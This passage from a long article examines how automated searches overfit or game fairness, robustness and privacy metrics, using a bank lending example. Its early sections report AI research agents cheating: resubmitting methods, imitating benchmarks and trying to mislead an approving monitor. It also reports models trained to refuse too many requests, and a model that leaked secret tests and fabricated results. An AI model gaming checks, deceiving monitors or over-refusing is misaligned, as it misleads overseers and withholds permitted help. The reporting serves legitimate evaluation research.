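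Instruction-following scores fell alongside the safety gains for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five failures. The methods still passed the capability check because its samples were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may have harmed other, unmeasured abilities and that their benchmarks only approximate behaviour in real use. They also did not test whether the safety gains would survive extensive further training.

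### What could explain the different outcomes

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Richter and colleagues | Dai and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | Five models, including GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| What the agent could try | Any script | A menu of known methods | Any training method within the rules |
| Role of the trust metric | A request in the instruction | The target of the tuning | The score itself |
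| Compared with | Dermatologists and expert pipelines | Conventional models | The untrained model and untested human ideas |

Chen and colleagues' agents had a newer model than the melanoma agents and far more attempts, about 150 for each failure instead of 20 per run. They also had a fixed score that included every benchmark. The melanoma agents were asked for fairness but had to work out how to measure it themselves, and most did not unless the instruction spelled out the methods.

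The tasks also differed in whether the model being trained could supply useful training material. A language model that lies under pressure can often produce the right answer, so an agent can train it on its own honest answers. About three-quarters of the proposed methods drew on text from the model being trained. However, a classifier that does not recognise melanoma on dark skin cannot provide good examples of it.

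Chen and colleagues chose targets with room for improvement. They left out benchmarks on which a model scored below 5 per cent, because a score that low might mean the model lacked the ability altogether. A similar standard might have excluded the darkest-skin group in the melanoma task, where AUC was often close to chance.

They also chose failures that existing benchmarks can measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research is riskier on tasks that are hard to supervise, because its output can look convincing and still contain errors that nobody notices. Fairness in melanoma detection is measurable, but the imagined dermatologist would have had to rely on the agent's own measurements.

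Using several benchmarks also seems to have mattered. When agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, their best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2 per cent on a second. On a third, it made the model worse, widening the gap by 12 per cent.

To find out which differences matter most, someone could give a 2026 model the melanoma task twice, once with only the written request and once with an external program that scores AUC and the gap. If the model failed both times, the training images would be the likely cause.

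### Agents that exploit the score

A good score can also come from a shortcut. Chen and colleagues' agents could raise safety scores by making a model refuse more requests. One experiment on jailbreaks included a check for excessive refusal. Methods that failed it closed 80 per cent of the gap on the benchmark the agents were optimising, compared with 29 per cent for those that passed. In the worst case in these experiments, the retrained model complied with only 6 per cent of harmless requests.

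After the main runs, another monitor detected outright cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved the code. Some attempts fell into more than one category. No cheating attempt became a reported method. The 2.4 per cent covers only what the monitor detected, and Anthropic warns that later models may reveal less of their cheating in their written reasoning.

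METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found so much cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not measure the model's ability reliably. METR says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested in the same setup, though it notes that the wording of instructions can affect the rate.

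METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
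| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.) OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), as quoted by R&D World, acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". Newer models can therefore also invent results, as the older models in the melanoma study did.

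METR is somewhat reassured that the cheating was open enough to detect. If later models appeared to cheat less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide their cheating.

These findings matter more when the score is a trust metric, because a false value can go unnoticed for longer. If an agent inflates the accuracy of a lending model, the bank will eventually see too many defaults. It can't check an equalised odds gap this way, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A script could shrink the reported gap by leaving small groups out of the calculation, without changing any decisions. With differential privacy, a script that trains the model and calculates $\varepsilon$ could report a strong guarantee for a run with too little noise, and testing the model would not reveal the error.

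A bank that uses such an agent should therefore write the scoring program itself and keep it, along with the test data, where the agent cannot read or change them. For privacy, the bank should calculate $\varepsilon$ from the training code that ran. It also has to decide before the search how to treat a script that cheats, since in METR's case that choice alone changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

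## How search overfits a trust metric to its validation data

Blocking an agent's access to the scoring program stops the agent from faking a score, but a score that hasn't been faked can still mislead. The bank measures a fairness gap on a limited number of applicants, so every measurement depends partly on chance. A search that keeps the smallest of many measured gaps therefore tends to keep one that is smaller than the true gap.

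### The smallest of 100 estimates

Suppose the validation set has 2,000 applicants from a larger group and 200 from a smaller one. If the bank could test a certain candidate on everyone who might ever apply, it would approve 40 per cent of the larger group and 30 per cent of the smaller one. Its true demographic parity gap is therefore 10 points. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one, is

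$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{200} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{2000}} = \sqrt{0.00105 + 0.00012} \approx 0.0342,$$

or 3.4 points. Nearly all of it comes from the smaller group. Ten times as many applicants from the larger group would lower it only to 3.3 points.

Now suppose the search scores 100 candidates that all have a true gap of 10 points, and that their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The smallest of 100 such draws lies on average 2.51 standard errors below the mean, so the smallest measured gap should be about

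$$10 - 2.51 \times 3.42 \approx 1.4 \text{ points}.$$

The bank would see a model that looks nearly fair, although no candidate is fairer than any other. (The calculation counts a gap in the smaller group's favour as negative.) Setting a limit of 5 points would not help, because each candidate has a 7 per cent chance of a measured gap below 5 points, so about seven of the 100 would pass.

In practice the errors are correlated, because the search scores every candidate on the same people. If the 200 applicants happen to include unusually many with high incomes, almost every candidate will approve too many of them and look fairer than it is. With a correlation of $\rho$ between any two candidates' errors, each error has a shared part with variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and a separate part with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. The shared part moves all the scores together, so it has no effect on which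 candidate wins. The separate part has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which is 1.71 points when $\rho$ is 0.75. The expected minimum is then

$$10 - 2.51 \times 1.71 \approx 5.7 \text{ points}.$$

That is still 4.3 points too low on average. The shared part adds an error of about 3 points in either direction, so roughly 40 per cent of such searches would find at least one candidate below 5 points.

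Candidates usually do differ in fairness, so part of the improvement is real. Suppose the true gaps vary around 10 points with a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation is again 0.75. Real differences then account for $4/(4+2.9)$, or 58 per cent, of the variance that decides the winner. The winner's measured gap is about 3.4 points on average, and its true gap is about 6.2. The bank gets a fairer model than a random pick, but its true gap is still much larger than the measured one.

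Robust accuracy is also a noisy estimate, even though it uses all the test inputs, not just those from a small group. A value of 50 per cent measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The bank calculates the privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ instead of measuring it, so $\varepsilon$ has no sampling error.

### Overtuning

A flattering score does not always mean that the search made a bad choice. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, give the two problems separate definitions. Let $\lambda^{*}_{t}$ be the incumbent, the candidate with the best validation score after $t$ trials. Let $\text{val}$ be its error on the validation data and $\text{test}$ its true error on new data. Then

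$$\text{meta-overfitting} = \text{test}(\lambda^{*}_{t}) - \text{val}(\lambda^{*}_{t}),$$

$$\text{overtuning} = \text{test}(\lambda^{*}_{t}) - \min_{t' \le t}\ \text{test}(\lambda^{*}_{t'}).$$

Meta-overfitting is the difference between validation and test scores. Overtuning is how much worse the final choice is than the best earlier incumbent. In this invented search, the error is a fairness gap, measured in points.

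| Incumbent | Validation gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 11 |
| Second | 8 | 7 |
| Third (final) | 5 | 9 |

Meta-overfitting is $9 - 5 = 4$ points, and overtuning is $9 - 7 = 2$ points. If the second incumbent's true gap had been 10, meta-overfitting would still be 4 points, but overtuning would be zero because the final choice would be the best incumbent.

To compare overtuning across tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide it by the largest true improvement over the first configuration. In the table, this ratio is $2/(11-7) = 0.5$, so the search lost half of that improvement. A value above 1 means the final choice is worse than the first configuration.

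They calculated this measure for published tuning runs from seven large studies, excluding the 38.5 per cent of runs in which no incumbent improved on the first configuration by at least 0.001 on the test data. Of the remaining runs, about 60 per cent showed no overtuning, and about 10 per cent ended with a worse configuration than the first. The excluded runs may include some in which the first configuration was truly the best and the search moved away from it, so the share of all runs that ended worse than they began could differ from 10 per cent.

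The amount of overtuning varied widely between studies. One had almost none, while in two others more than half of the runs showed some and more than 15 per cent ended worse than they began. A closer analysis of one of those two found that tuning on 5,000 rows instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, as for a simple linear model.

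Schneider and colleagues looked only at predictive scores such as accuracy, so we can only infer that trust metrics behave the same way. The inference is reasonable for fairness gaps because overtuning was worse with less data, and the precision of a gap depends mainly on the smallest group, which may be a small part of the dataset.

### Direct tests

Few studies have tested this inference directly. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, a 2023 survey, found no papers that measured how testing and validation choices affect a model's later fairness.

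Cruz and colleagues studied fraud detection using more than 500,000 applications for bank accounts. They chose models on validation data and scored the winners on separate test data, averaging over 15 runs. Their fairness score is the lower group's false positive rate as a percentage of the higher group's. For the four fairness-aware searches, it was 3.1 to 6.1 points higher on the test data than on the validation data. It also rose by 2.8 to 3.2 points for three searches that ignored fairness, so the test data probably happened to give fairer results. If selection had inflated the validation scores, the fairness-aware searches should have gained less than the others from validation to test, but they did not.

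This is good evidence that the results of a fairness search can hold up on new data when the dataset is very large, but it is a poor guide to what would happen at a bank with 200 applicants in its smaller group.

In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) tested a random forest on a small dataset, the 1,000 German credit records, but their objectives were precision and recall. They compared Pareto fronts by hypervolume, the area that a front dominates. Candidates on the same validation front can dominate one another on test data. They therefore calculated a pessimistic hypervolume from the returned candidates that did worst on test data, and an optimistic one from those that did best.

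| Candidates tried | Validation | Test, pessimistic | Test, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.565 | 0.583 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.597 | 0.613 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.606 | 0.627 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.572 | 0.638 |

When the search grew from 200 to 500 candidates, the validation result improved while the pessimistic test result got worse. A user who picked a model from the longer search's front could end up with a worse one than a user who picked from the shorter search's front. These results come from one dataset with a validation set of 200 people, so the exact numbers could easily change with another split. Feurer and colleagues list fairness and predictive performance among the pairs of objectives they want to test next.

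Two other studies found that fairness can overfit during training. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), a penalty for unequal losses made face recognition models fairer on the training data but not significantly fairer on validation or test data. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar fairness gap between training and test data for every method tried on COMPAS, especially when there were few training examples. Scoring on validation data exposes this overfitting, but a search can also overfit the validation data.

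### D-hacking

P-hacking is repeating an analysis until it gives a statistically significant result. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) uses the term discrimination hacking, or d-hacking, for choosing a model because it looks fair on a particular sample. A firm may do this by accident. It may also do it on purpose, just as it may choose a flattering metric.

The first experiment used 2,754 mortgage records from Boston and four types of model, each trained with a method that reduces the demographic parity gap between men and women. It ran on ten random splits, each with 80 per cent of the data for training and 20 per cent for testing. The table gives the average gap and the gap on the split where logistic regression did best.

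| Model | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on one split |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Logistic regression was by far the least fair model on average but the fairest on this split, so a bank that had used only this split would have chosen logistic regression. Black and colleagues picked the split afterwards to illustrate the problem, so the result can't be used to estimate how often such a mistake happens. Noise in a test set of about 551 people probably explains only part of the change, because the models were also retrained for each split.

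On the German credit data, the gap for logistic regression was 9.2 per cent on average and 0.8 per cent on its best split. The averages for the four models were all between 8.1 and 9.2 per cent, so the models differed little. Each test set had only 200 people. Even with two groups of 100 and approval rates of 70 per cent, the standard error of the gap would be 6.5 points, and a fair model would show a gap averaging about 5 points in one direction or the other.

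A second experiment tested models on a different population. Black and colleagues trained and tested models on mortgage records from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, then applied them to a more rural area nearby. They did the same with census income data from California and Tennessee.

| Model | Suffolk County | More rural area | California | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.8% | 12.1% | 7.8% | 10.2% |
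| Logistic regression | 8.7% | 30.6% | 3.5% | 9.7% |
| Random forest | 1.0% | 5.9% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| Support vector machine | 1.1% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 11.5% |

All eight gaps grew, and in both cases the model that looked fairest at first was not the fairest in the new place. The most striking jump, from 8.7 to 30.6 per cent, may be partly noise. The four accuracy figures for Suffolk County all correspond to whole numbers of people out of 127, which suggests a test set of that size. With so few people, the 8.7 per cent could be luck, especially as the same type of model averaged 20 per cent in the first experiment. The census results are more reliable because the test sets had about 9,800 people in California and 3,400 in Tennessee.

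More validation data from Suffolk County would make the estimate of the gap there more precise, but it would not show how large the gap is in other populations. A bank that plans to lend in other places needs test data from those places.

### Repeated splits

A single validation set uses only part of the data. If the 200 and 2,000 applicants in the first example are a fifth of the bank's records, five-fold cross-validation can score each candidate on all 1,000 and 10,000. This lowers the standard error from 3.4 to about 1.5 points. With a correlation of 0.75, the smallest of 100 measured gaps should then be about 8.1 points instead of 5.7, much closer to the true value of 10. The bank should pool the predictions from all five folds before it calculates the gap, because noise in each fold would push up an average of five absolute gaps.

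Strong evidence supports this remedy for predictive scores. The next table gives estimates from Schneider and colleagues' statistical analysis for the accuracy of a linear model after a random search of 500 candidates on 500 rows of data. The last column is the difference in test accuracy between the chosen candidate and the best one the search tried.

| Validation method | Training runs per candidate | Validation accuracy minus test accuracy | Loss from choosing the wrong candidate |
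|---|---|---|---|
| One split | 1 | 3.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 5 | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |
| Five-fold, repeated five times | 25 | 0.2 points | 0.3 points |

Most of the benefit comes from the first five training runs. Repeating cross-validation averages out random differences between splits, but it adds no new people to the data. If the bank's 1,000 records from the smaller group are unusual, every repetition will have the same bias.

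### Reshuffling

Reshuffling means drawing a new random split for every candidate, which takes no extra training. Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, found that a single reshuffled split often produced a final model about as good as five-fold cross-validation did, with a fifth of the training runs.

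The result is surprising because reshuffling makes the errors less correlated, which makes the winning score more overoptimistic. Two random validation sets that each contain a fifth of the data share, on average, only a fifth of their members. In the bank's example, reshuffling lowers the correlation from 0.75 to 0.15 and lowers the smallest of 100 measured gaps from about 5.7 points to 2.1.

Nagler and colleagues explain the benefit of reshuffling as a kind of hedge. On a fixed split, similar settings have similar random errors in their scores, so a whole region of poor settings can look better than the best region. With reshuffling, each candidate's score has its own random error, so at least one of the good candidates is likely to score well. This helps when many settings are about equally good and the scores are noisy, but it only adds noise when a few settings are clearly best.

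Later results from Schneider and colleagues fit this explanation. For searches that used a single split and optimised AUC, reshuffling lowered the odds of overtuning by about 23 per cent but increased meta-overfitting. Across all metrics and validation methods, however, reshuffling slightly raised the odds of overtuning. Nagler and colleagues also found that on small datasets it usually hurt results for log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Neither study tested fairness gaps. A bank that tries reshuffling should not report the winning candidate's validation gap as a measure of its fairness.

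### Nested validation

Nested validation puts the entire search inside another round of cross-validation. The bank sets aside a fifth of its data, runs the search on the rest, and measures the winner's gap on that fifth. It does this five times, with a different fifth each time. No search uses the data on which its winner is measured, so the average gap is a fair estimate of the gap this search procedure produces.

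Nested cross-validation with 100 candidates and five folds at each level takes 2,500 training runs, plus 500 for a final search on all the data. It estimates the quality of the whole procedure, not of the one model that the bank will deploy, and it does not improve the choice of model.

To improve the choice of model, the bank can use the validation data to make a shortlist and a separate selection set to pick the winner. Schneider and colleagues cite a study of 118 datasets by Lévesque in which this made the final models worse, because it left less data for the search. The loss could be severe for a small group. If the bank moves 100 of the 200 applicants and half of the larger group to a selection set, the standard error in each half rises from 3.4 to 4.8 points.

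### Limits on a confidence bound

A search with a fairness constraint normally accepts any candidate whose measured gap on validation data is within the limit. Feurer and colleagues warn that such a candidate can exceed the limit on test data. The search can instead require an upper confidence bound on the gap to be within the limit, as CPS does with the missed-attack rate of chatbot prompts.

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes a general framework for this, called learn-then-test. For each candidate, the bank starts from the hypothesis that the candidate's true risk is above the limit, and accepts it only if the data would be very unlikely under that hypothesis. The framework also controls the chance of accepting any bad candidate from the whole set. The simplest way to do this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the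 permitted chance of error among the candidates, as in CPS.

Suppose the bank sets a limit of 10 points and allows a 5 per cent chance of error. For one candidate with a standard error of 3.42 points, the bound is the measured gap plus a margin of $1.645 \times 3.42 \approx 5.6$ points, so the candidate passes if its measured gap is at most 4.4. With 100 candidates, the allowed chance of error for each falls to 0.05 per cent and the margin grows to $3.29 \times 3.42 \approx 11.3$ points, so even a candidate with a measured gap of zero would fail. With ten times as many applicants in both groups, the margin would be about 3.6 points, and candidates with measured gaps of up to 6.4 would pass.

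Pareto Testing avoids most of this loss. As *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes it, the method finds and orders the most promising candidates, then tests them one at a time, each at the full 5 per cent level, until one fails. The margin therefore stays at 5.6 points if 200 and 2,000 applicants are available for the tests. The bank has to choose the order using other data, and a poor first candidate can end the procedure before it accepts any.

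A mathematical proof supports this remedy, and it is stronger evidence than the experiments that support reshuffling. The proof assumes that the test data come from the population that the model will serve. Farzaneh and Simeone also consider only settings that people can change after training, such as the cut-off for approving a loan. The same kind of test can apply to a fixed list of trained models, as long as the bank did not use the test data to train or choose them.

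The probability term in FairBO only guides the choice of which candidate to train next. FairBO still evaluates each trained candidate by its measured fairness gap, so the term does not protect against overfitting to the validation data.

### A test set used once

A test set not used in the search gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the signed difference in approval rates. If the selected pipeline has a measured gap of 6 points on a test set with 200 applicants in one group and 2,000 in the other, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 13 points. The bank should report this interval with the estimate.

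The estimate stops being unbiased if the bank dislikes the result, searches again and reuses the same test set. A model with a true gap of 10 points has a 7 per cent chance of showing a measured gap below 5 points. If the bank tests ten such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one shows a gap below 5 points is slightly more than half.

Reuse may do less harm when the test set is large and the metric is ordinary accuracy. Schneider and colleagues cite a study of Kaggle competitions by Roelofs and others that found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though entrants scored many models on the same test set. Black and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that models can overfit a hidden test set. These descriptions conflict, and neither establishes how reuse affects a fairness gap measured in a group of 200.

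Black and colleagues recommend that firms write down their fairness test before they run it and record every analysis they try. They also suggest that regulators test lending models on a confidential set of hypothetical applicants that is updated regularly. In US discrimination cases, courts often require plaintiffs to show that a disparity is statistically significant. Black and colleagues argue that a firm claiming its model is fair should have to meet a similar standard.

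### How many people the smaller group needs

Suppose the bank wants to detect a true gap of 5 points, between approval rates of 40 per cent in the larger group and 35 per cent in the smaller one. A common standard is a two-sided test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap. The gap must then be at least $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors. If the smaller group has $n$ people and the larger group ten times as many, this requires

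$$n \ge \frac{2.80^2 \left(0.35 \times 0.65 + \dfrac{0.40 \times 0.60}{10}\right)}{0.05^2} \approx 790.$$

If the larger group stays at 2,000 people, the smaller one needs about 1,150. With only 200, the test would detect the gap less than a third of the time, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence that the model is fair.

Checking equalised odds takes more applicants, because the true positive rate covers only those who would repay. Detecting a difference between true positive rates of 80 and 75 per cent takes about 640 people who would repay in the smaller group, again with ten times as many in the larger group. If 40 per cent of the smaller group would repay, that group must contain about 1,600 applicants. Testing 100 candidate pipelines for a demographic parity gap with a Bonferroni correction raises the requirement from 790 to about 1,900.

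Collecting more applicants at random is an inefficient way to reach these numbers, since ten of every eleven would come from the larger group. Weerts and colleagues suggest sampling more people from small groups when random sampling cannot supply enough. A bank could gather older records or data from other branches, provided those applicants resemble the people it will lend to.

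## How a search can satisfy the metric and miss the goal

Even with enough applicants in every group to measure a fairness gap accurately, the bank can pick the wrong model. It wants to stop disadvantaging Group 2, but the metric only compares approval rates. Some candidate models reduce the gap without helping anyone, and the bank cannot identify them from the score alone.

A stronger search is more likely to satisfy the metric and miss the goal. Suppose one candidate in 200 has a tiny gap for a bad reason and would be selected if the search tried it. A search of ten candidates has a 5 per cent chance of including one. The chance rises to 39 per cent with 100 candidates and 99 per cent with 1,000. A search that learns from its scores may find one sooner, because it tries more candidates like those that scored well. More validation data can correct a lucky score, but here it would only confirm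 that the gap is small.

### Levelling down

Suppose the bank approves 40 of 100 applicants in Group 1 and 30 of 100 in Group 2. It can close the gap by approving ten more people in Group 2 or by refusing ten more in Group 1. The second option denies ten people a loan without giving one to anyone else. This is called levelling down, and *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) points out that it does not directly benefit the worse-off group.

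The most accurate way to close a gap between groups can be to refuse more applicants. Suppose a search could close the gap either by refusing the ten weakest approved applicants in Group 1, six of whom would repay, or by approving the ten strongest refused applicants in Group 2, three of whom would repay. Refusing the ten in Group 1 adds six mistakes and removes four, while approving the ten in Group 2 adds seven and removes three. A search that selects the more accurate model would therefore refuse the ten in Group 1.

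In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) measured how often this happens with image classifiers. They tuned an ordinary model on each of seven datasets and compared it with 13 other methods, most designed to reduce bias. Their counts on the test data add up as follows.

| Result compared with the tuned ordinary model | Method and dataset pairs |
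|---|---|
| Both groups did better | 29 |
| The worse-off group gained and the better-off group lost | 9 |
| Both groups did worse | 39 |
| The better-off group gained and the worse-off group lost | 13 |

Many of the differences are under one point, so chance probably explains some of the 39. But the pattern also appears in a method that directly penalises the gap. In recognising wavy hair on CelebA, it cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 6.8 to 5.9 points. The gap narrowed because the better-off group lost about 1.5 points of accuracy while the worse-off group lost 0.6.

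A search can also make the opposite error and reject a change that helps both groups. RandAugment, which randomly alters the training images, improved results for both groups on all seven test sets but slightly widened the gap between them on five, so a search that minimised only the gap would have rejected it on those five.

Results differed for tabular data, which is closer to the bank's case. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight mitigation methods on 44 tasks and found that they mostly moved benefits from the advantaged group to the disadvantaged one. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable predictions rose by a large amount in 37.5 to 84.4 per cent of tasks, while the advantaged group's rate fell by a large amount in 31.3 to 62.5 per cent. The bank should therefore expect its search to produce such transfers more often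 than pure levelling down, and people should decide whether they are acceptable.

Levelling down has also happened in a deployed system. In 2022, Meta agreed with the US Department of Justice to even out who sees housing advertisements on its platforms. Its Variance Reduction System (VRS) adjusts an advertiser's bids while the advertisement runs to reduce the difference between each group's share of the views and its share of eligible users. If men and women each make up 50 per cent of eligible users but get 40 and 60 per cent of the views, the "variance" is 10 per cent.

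*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 pairs of identical advertisements, one with Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) and one without. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10 per cent without VRS and below 10 per cent with it. But VRS reduced the average number of people reached by 9.82 per cent and raised the cost of reaching them by 12.02 per cent. In four of the six pairs for a hair product, both groups saw the advertisement less with VRS.

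The variance result is partly circular, because the researchers estimated the eligible shares from the VRS advertisements. The fall in reach does not depend on that estimate, but each pair ran on two separate audiences, so competition from other advertisers may have differed. The loss also seems avoidable, because an alternative that split the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group than VRS did, at lower cost.

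The target is also narrow because it counts views instead of people. An advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no variance.

### Groups outside the metric

A search can also close the gaps it measures and leave large ones between groups that nobody listed. Suppose the bank has 100 applicants in each of four groups and approves these shares:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | All ages |
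|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Men | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Both sexes | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The model has no gap by sex or by age, but older women are 20 points behind older men. A search with limits on both gaps would accept it.

In the best-known real case, described in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial face analysis systems had error rates up to 34 points higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The affected group may not be purely demographic. *CIFA* (2026) looks for failures that arise when lighting, pose or image quality combines with a demographic attribute.

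If the objective covers every combination of attributes, the groups soon become too small to compare reliably. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) notes that the number of combinations grows exponentially, leaving few samples in each. Five yes-or-no attributes make 32 groups, so a validation set of 2,200 applicants would average 69 per group, far fewer than the hundreds the bank needs to detect a gap of 5 points.

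Bias mitigation can also widen an unmeasured gap. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the example of salaries, which may be lower both for women and for people who look after children. A correction based only on sex can leave fathers who care for their children worse off.

The size of such side effects depends on the method. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) measured how methods that target bias by sex affect bias by race, and vice versa. Five methods had side effects of at most 5 per cent, while two others, Fair-SMOTE and FairGenerate, had much larger ones. Two of the five are versions of the paper's own method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

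### One trust property at the expense of another

A search that optimises fairness may reduce robustness, and vice versa. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes how each can happen. Fairness interventions can move training examples closer to the model's decision boundary, so a smaller change to the input is enough to flip a prediction. Adversarial training can widen the differences in accuracy between classes.

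*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) measured the trade-off on Adult, a census dataset for predicting high incomes. The attacker could alter six numerical columns, such as age and weekly hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The paper compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a limit on the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities.

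The table gives results under attack. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for high earners and low earners, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The last column is the true positive rate for men minus the rate for women.

| Model and training | Balanced accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Difference in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 64.1% | 23.9 points | +14.0 points |
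| Logistic regression, adversarial | 71.9% | 19.2 points | +16.1 points |
| Logistic regression, adversarial with limit | 67.3% | 9.2 points | −2.7 points |
| Small network, ordinary | 62.8% | 24.2 points | +6.4 points |
| Small network, adversarial | 74.2% | 18.9 points | +9.9 points |
| Small network, adversarial with limit | 71.1% | 9.6 points | −9.8 points |

The limit halved the parity gap but lowered balanced accuracy by 3.1 to 4.6 points, and both models remained more accurate under attack than with ordinary training. With the tightest limit, the logistic regression had almost no parity gap, but its balanced accuracy fell to 59.0 per cent, lower than without adversarial training.

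The last column shows a problem that the parity gap does not measure. In the small network, high-earning men were 9.9 points more likely than high-earning women to get the right prediction without the limit, and 9.8 points less likely with it. The reversal in the logistic regression is less certain, because results varied by about 5 points across only three runs.

Rivas and Frank also prove that a parity gap of zero does not limit this difference, even when base rates are equal. If half of each group would repay, the bank could approve all the repayers in Group 1, all the defaulters in Group 2 and no one else, and both approval rates would be 50 per cent.

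Average robust accuracy can hide a similar problem. *GF-Score* (2026) cites evidence that robust accuracy can differ by more than 30 points between classes. The bank's payslip reader could have a good average even if one digit is easy to attack.

*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports that, on CIFAR-10, adding two adjustments to its method raised the weakest class's accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.0 to 35.0 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 50.25 to 49.17 per cent. That seems a good trade, but a search scored on average accuracy would reject the adjustments.

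Making a model more robust to one attacker can also make it less robust to another. Zimmer and Karame found that changing the learning rate had opposite effects on robustness to transfer attacks and query attacks.

Differential privacy can reduce accuracy most for small groups, because DP-SGD caps every record's gradient at the same length. Suppose a batch has 246 typical borrowers with gradients of length 1, and ten unusual borrowers whom the model still predicts badly, with gradients of length 5. Without a cap, the unusual borrowers contribute 50 of the total length of 296, or 17 per cent. With a cap of 1, they contribute ten of 256, or 4 per cent. The model would learn less from them, though average accuracy might hardly change. How much accuracy they lose depends on the data, so the bank should measure it for each group.

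### Choosing a flattering metric

The failures described so far are unintentional, but *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two ways to deliberately make an unfair model look fair. Intra-metric hacking keeps one metric and changes which sensitive attributes the analysis includes. Inter-metric hacking keeps the attribute and tries different metrics until one makes the model look fair.

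Bias metrics can disagree about which group a model is biased against, and some can miss a large difference in accuracy. Researchers demonstrated both problems with a model that predicts how much health care people use. Going only by the direction of the difference, four of the 12 metrics they calculated for race showed bias against white people and eight showed bias against black people. In a simulation where the model was 70 percentage points less accurate for one group, three of the 12 metrics still showed no significant bias.

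For intra-metric hacking, they used all 134 yes-or-no attributes in the data. The difference between racial groups in true positive rate was 12.1 points, and its 95 per cent confidence interval just excluded zero. With a Bonferroni correction for 134 comparisons, the interval ran from −33.4 to 9.3 points, so the difference was no longer significant. The difference in error rate also lost its significance, while the demographic parity gap of 8.4 points kept it. (The paper's text has these last two the wrong way round, judging by its table.)

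Meding and Hagendorff recommend correcting for multiple comparisons to prevent false alarms. However, a firm that wants to look fair could add irrelevant attributes to the test until the correction makes a real gap statistically insignificant. This fails if the firm must instead show that the gap is below a limit, because each extra comparison then makes the test harder to pass.

### One model, 28 scores

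A firm can also keep both the metric and the attribute and change how it evaluates the model. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, trained models to predict which people on low incomes have public health insurance. Nine design decisions, such as how to group ages and where to set the cut-off, gave 61,440 models. They then calculated each model's equalised odds gap by race in 28 ways:

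- They compared every racial group separately, or white people with everyone else.
- They kept or left out the small groups that some of the models had not seen in training.
- They used all the test data or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles only.

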